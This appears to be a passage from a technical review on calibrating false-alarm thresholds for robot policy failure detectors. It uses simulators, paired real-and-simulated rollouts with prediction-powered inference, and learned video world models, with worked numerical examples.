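An engineer could add a margin for the gap between simulation and reality. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this gap as a bounded distribution shift, as Zhao and colleagues do. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) uses a one-sided distance, which suits false alarms better. Let ε be the most by which the share of real successes scoring above any threshold exceeds the share of simulated ones. The false-alarm rate is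 then at most α + ε, and ε is zero if the simulated share is at least as large at every threshold. But estimating ε requires real successes. With 22 of them, a standard 90% confidence limit adds 23 percentage points to the estimate, while ranking the same 22 scores directly supports a false-alarm limit of 10%.

### Training in LIBERO, calibrating on a real arm

*SAFECAST* tests a simulation-trained detector on a real Franka arm. The researchers trained the detector on π0 rollouts in LIBERO, set its threshold with disturbed real rollouts, and tested it on other real rollouts. They compared it with a detector trained and calibrated only on real data. The last two rows of the table are reference points for a test set with 58% failures, the share in the paper's main real π0 test.

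| Detector | F1 | ROC-AUC over the chosen targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real training, real calibration | 0.478 | 0.228 |
| Simulated training, real calibration | 0.523 | 0.410 |
| *Random alarms at exactly the target rate* | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| *Alarm on every rollout* | 0.732 | 0 |

As in the paper's other tests, the ROC-AUC covers only the part of the curve within the range of target false-alarm rates, here 10% to 90%. If the actual rates match the targets, random alarms give an area of (0.9² − 0.1²)/2 = 0.40, not 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 0.80. Both values shrink if the actual rates cover a narrower range, and a detector that always raises an alarm has zero area because its curve is a single point. The rise from 0.228 to 0.410 could therefore come from a better ranking, thresholds that reach higher false-alarm rates, or both.

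On both measures, the simulation-trained detector performs only slightly better than random alarms. One possible reason is that the policy weights changed. On the real arm, π0 ran from a checkpoint for that type of robot, fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations. If the simulated rollouts came from a checkpoint fine-tuned for LIBERO, as is common, the detector was also applied to features whose meaning had changed.

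The real data sets were small. For this policy, the paper lists 76 real training rollouts, 23 of them successful, and 539 simulated ones. Its pool of disturbed real calibration rollouts has 21 failures and only nine successes, the minimum for a 10% target. The advantage over real training also depends on which real-trained detector is used for comparison. In the paper's main real π0 test, both versions trained with disturbed real rollouts had a higher F1 than the 0.523 here. The real-only detector in the table matches none of the versions in that test, so the data or settings must differ.

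The threshold came from real rollouts, so this experiment is evidence about training in simulation, not about calibrating there. The mug-lifting tests by Farid and colleagues are better evidence for simulated calibration, though they cover only one task. The overall error rate averaged 9% in simulation and was 11% on the real arm.

### Wrong outcomes move the threshold

Calibration uses only successful rollouts, so a simulator that mislabels success also distorts the threshold or the measured detection rate. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators often eject an object after the policy has placed it correctly. In one common case, the physics engine calculates that the object overlaps its container's wall by about 2 cm when the two do not touch. After the researchers reduced a tolerance in the engine, one policy succeeded in 98 of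 100 new episodes instead of 89.

If the rollouts with ejected objects have typical scores, losing them hardly changes the threshold. Simulator errors have a larger effect on the measured detection rate. If nine of 11 recorded failures are really simulator errors, a detector that correctly flags only the two true failures appears to catch just 18% of failures.

World models that generate video often err in the opposite direction, by overestimating success. In *DreamTrue* (2026), earlier world models generated video of completed tasks even after the grasp had failed. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that tasks were easier in both models it tested than in reality.

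False successes raise the threshold. In the earlier example, success scores center on 0 and failure scores on 2. Suppose one in ten calibration "successes" is a failure that the world model turned into a success but that kept its high score. The threshold for a 10% false-alarm target then rises from 1.28 to 1.72. On the real robot, the false-alarm rate drops to 4%, and the detection rate falls from 76% to 61%. A user who checked only the false-alarm rate would miss the problem, because 4% is within the target.

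### Correcting the simulator with paired rollouts

Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain, and it gives valid confidence limits even when the predictions are biased. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply it to robots. They repeat each of n real tests in simulation with the same object and starting position, then run N additional simulated tests. The method assumes that the conditions in the real tests and the additional simulated tests come from the same distribution.

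They use it to estimate how well a policy performs, but the same formula can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate. Fix a threshold and suppose, for now, that every rollout succeeds. Let Yᵢ be 1 if real rollout i triggers an alarm and 0 if it does not. Let fᵢ be the same for its simulated twin, and gⱼ the same for each further simulated rollout. The estimate is

F̂ = (g₁ + … + g_N)/N + [(Y₁ − f₁) + … + (Yₙ − fₙ)]/n.

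The part before the brackets is the false-alarm rate in simulation. The bracketed part, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, measures the simulator's error on the pairs. Adding it removes the bias on average, however large the bias is. A poor simulator makes the estimate noisy instead of wrong, because

Var(F̂) = Var(g)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Real rollouts alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n. With a large N, adding simulation reduces this variance only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y), which requires the simulated twins to trigger alarms in mostly the same cases as the real rollouts.

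Suppose 12 of 100 real successes trigger an alarm, so the estimated false-alarm rate from real data alone is 12%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. In both columns below, 14 of the 100 simulated twins trigger an alarm, and so do 15% of 10,000 further simulated rollouts.

| | Good simulator | Poor simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with an alarm in both | 10 | 2 |
| Alarm only on the real robot | 2 | 10 |
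| Alarm only in simulation | 4 | 12 |
| Alarm in neither | 84 | 76 |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 15% + 12% − 14% = 13% | 15% + 12% − 14% = 13% |
| Standard error | 2.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Real rollouts that would be as precise alone | 173 | 48 |

With the good simulator, 100 real rollouts are as informative as 173 without it. The poor simulator has the same overall alarm rate, but its alarms occur in the wrong rollouts, and using it wastes half the real data.

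Giving the simulated terms a weight below 1 prevents that loss. With the best weight for each simulator, the standard errors would be 2.2 and 3.2 points, so the poor simulator would do no harm. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses this approach on self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. But the engineer has to estimate the weight and the remaining variance from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues warn that the resulting confidence intervals can contain the true value less often than stated.

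When false alarms are rare, simulation has little room to help. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the simulated twins must disagree with the real robot in fewer than about 5% of pairs for simulation to help. A simulator that never triggered an alarm would provide no information, yet it would disagree in just 5% of pairs.

### How much real testing it saves

Badithela and colleagues tested policies on a real Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and copied the robot, cameras and table into a simulator. Each estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated rollouts.

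| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real results | Variance of the difference | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on one task | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, halving the variance reduced the number of tests needed by only about a quarter, because confidence intervals that hold for small samples are wider than the variance alone suggests. In the last row, π0 had an average score of 0.98 out of 1, so there was almost no variation for a simulator to predict. An engineer who wants a very low false-alarm rate faces the same problem.

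A single simulated repeat of a real run seldom matches it closely, since small differences in position can change the outcome. These correlations therefore use the same random seeds in simulation and the real world, and average 20 simulated runs from positions within a 2 cm square. For the diffusion policy, each real result was also an average over five starting positions, so 60 pairs required 300 real rollouts. A failure detector could average simulated runs in the same way by setting fᵢ to the share of simulated twins that trigger an alarm.

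Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, weight real trials by how confidently a set of randomized simulators predicts the next result, without requiring the simulators to resemble reality closely. They prove when this beats a plain average, but their method too estimates average performance.

### Learned world models as simulators

Building a physics simulation of every kitchen is slow, while a video world model can start from a photograph. Several 2026 papers report that such models predict which policies do well. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real results. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, a conference abstract of the same work by Jeon, Ye and colleagues, bases that figure on eight policies. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877, with 20 real and 50 generated rollouts per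 policy. With so few policies, the difference between these numbers means little. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

Errors can also be large even when the correlation is high. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a baseline world model had a correlation of 0.91 with the LIBERO simulator across eight policies, but it underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The paper's own model was within 7 points for all eight.

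More importantly, these are correlations across policies, while prediction-powered inference needs correlation across individual rollouts of one policy. A world model could correctly predict an 80% success rate for one policy and 40% for another, yet still be wrong about which attempts succeed.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, found a related gap in two simulated walking and running tasks. Their learned models ranked 45 policies per task well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.96 and 0.80. But testing two policies from the same starting states did little to cancel the model's errors. The errors had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.09, and matching the starting states changed the standard deviation by less than 3%. Ariq and Ahmad attribute this to the policies' paths separating over 500 steps. A real rollout and its generated counterpart may also diverge,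 especially on long tasks.

### From a false-alarm estimate to a threshold

The estimator above assumed that every rollout succeeds. In practice, a real success may have a twin that fails, and nobody knows which of the further simulated attempts would have succeeded on the real robot. One solution is to score every attempt, whatever its outcome:

- 1 − α for a success with an alarm
- −α for a success without one
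- 0 for a failure

The average of these values is the success rate times (F − α), where F is the false-alarm rate, so it is below zero exactly when F is below the target α. An engineer can apply the paired estimator to this average, starting from a very high threshold and lowering it until the upper confidence limit is no longer below zero. This is fixed-sequence testing, so trying many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee.

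Even with a flawless simulator, the method does not help when the real sample is very small. Suppose an engineer runs 22 successful pairs of real and simulated rollouts, and neither the real robot nor its simulated twin raises an alarm. The engineer can then be 90% confident that the real robot raises an alarm where its twin does not in at most 10% of successes. The 22 real successes alone would have given the same 10% limit. The method starts to reduce the number of real rollouts needed when samples are larger and include some false alarms.

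Two existing methods calibrate prediction rules by supplementing scarce labeled data with unlabeled or synthetic data. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) tunes a threshold-like setting with few labeled and many unlabeled examples, and tests the method on images and time series. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) adds synthetic data to a small real calibration set for conformal prediction, with a coverage guarantee that holds however much the real and synthetic distributions differ.

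A search up to December 2026 found no published test that uses either method, or paired real and simulated rollouts, to set the alarm threshold of a robot failure detector. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports a related result. After a world model was trained to respond to failed actions, its predictions three-quarters of the way through an episode reached 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate, up from 53%. But these predictions were for rollouts in the training data, and the paper does not present the 10% as a threshold for use on a robot.

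The data for a first test would be fairly easy to collect, because *PiL-World* (2026) already starts real and generated rollouts of the same policy from the same camera image and instruction. Recording a detector's maximum score in each rollout would show whether a generated rollout triggers an alarm when its real counterpart does, and so whether simulation could reduce the number of real rollouts needed for calibration.
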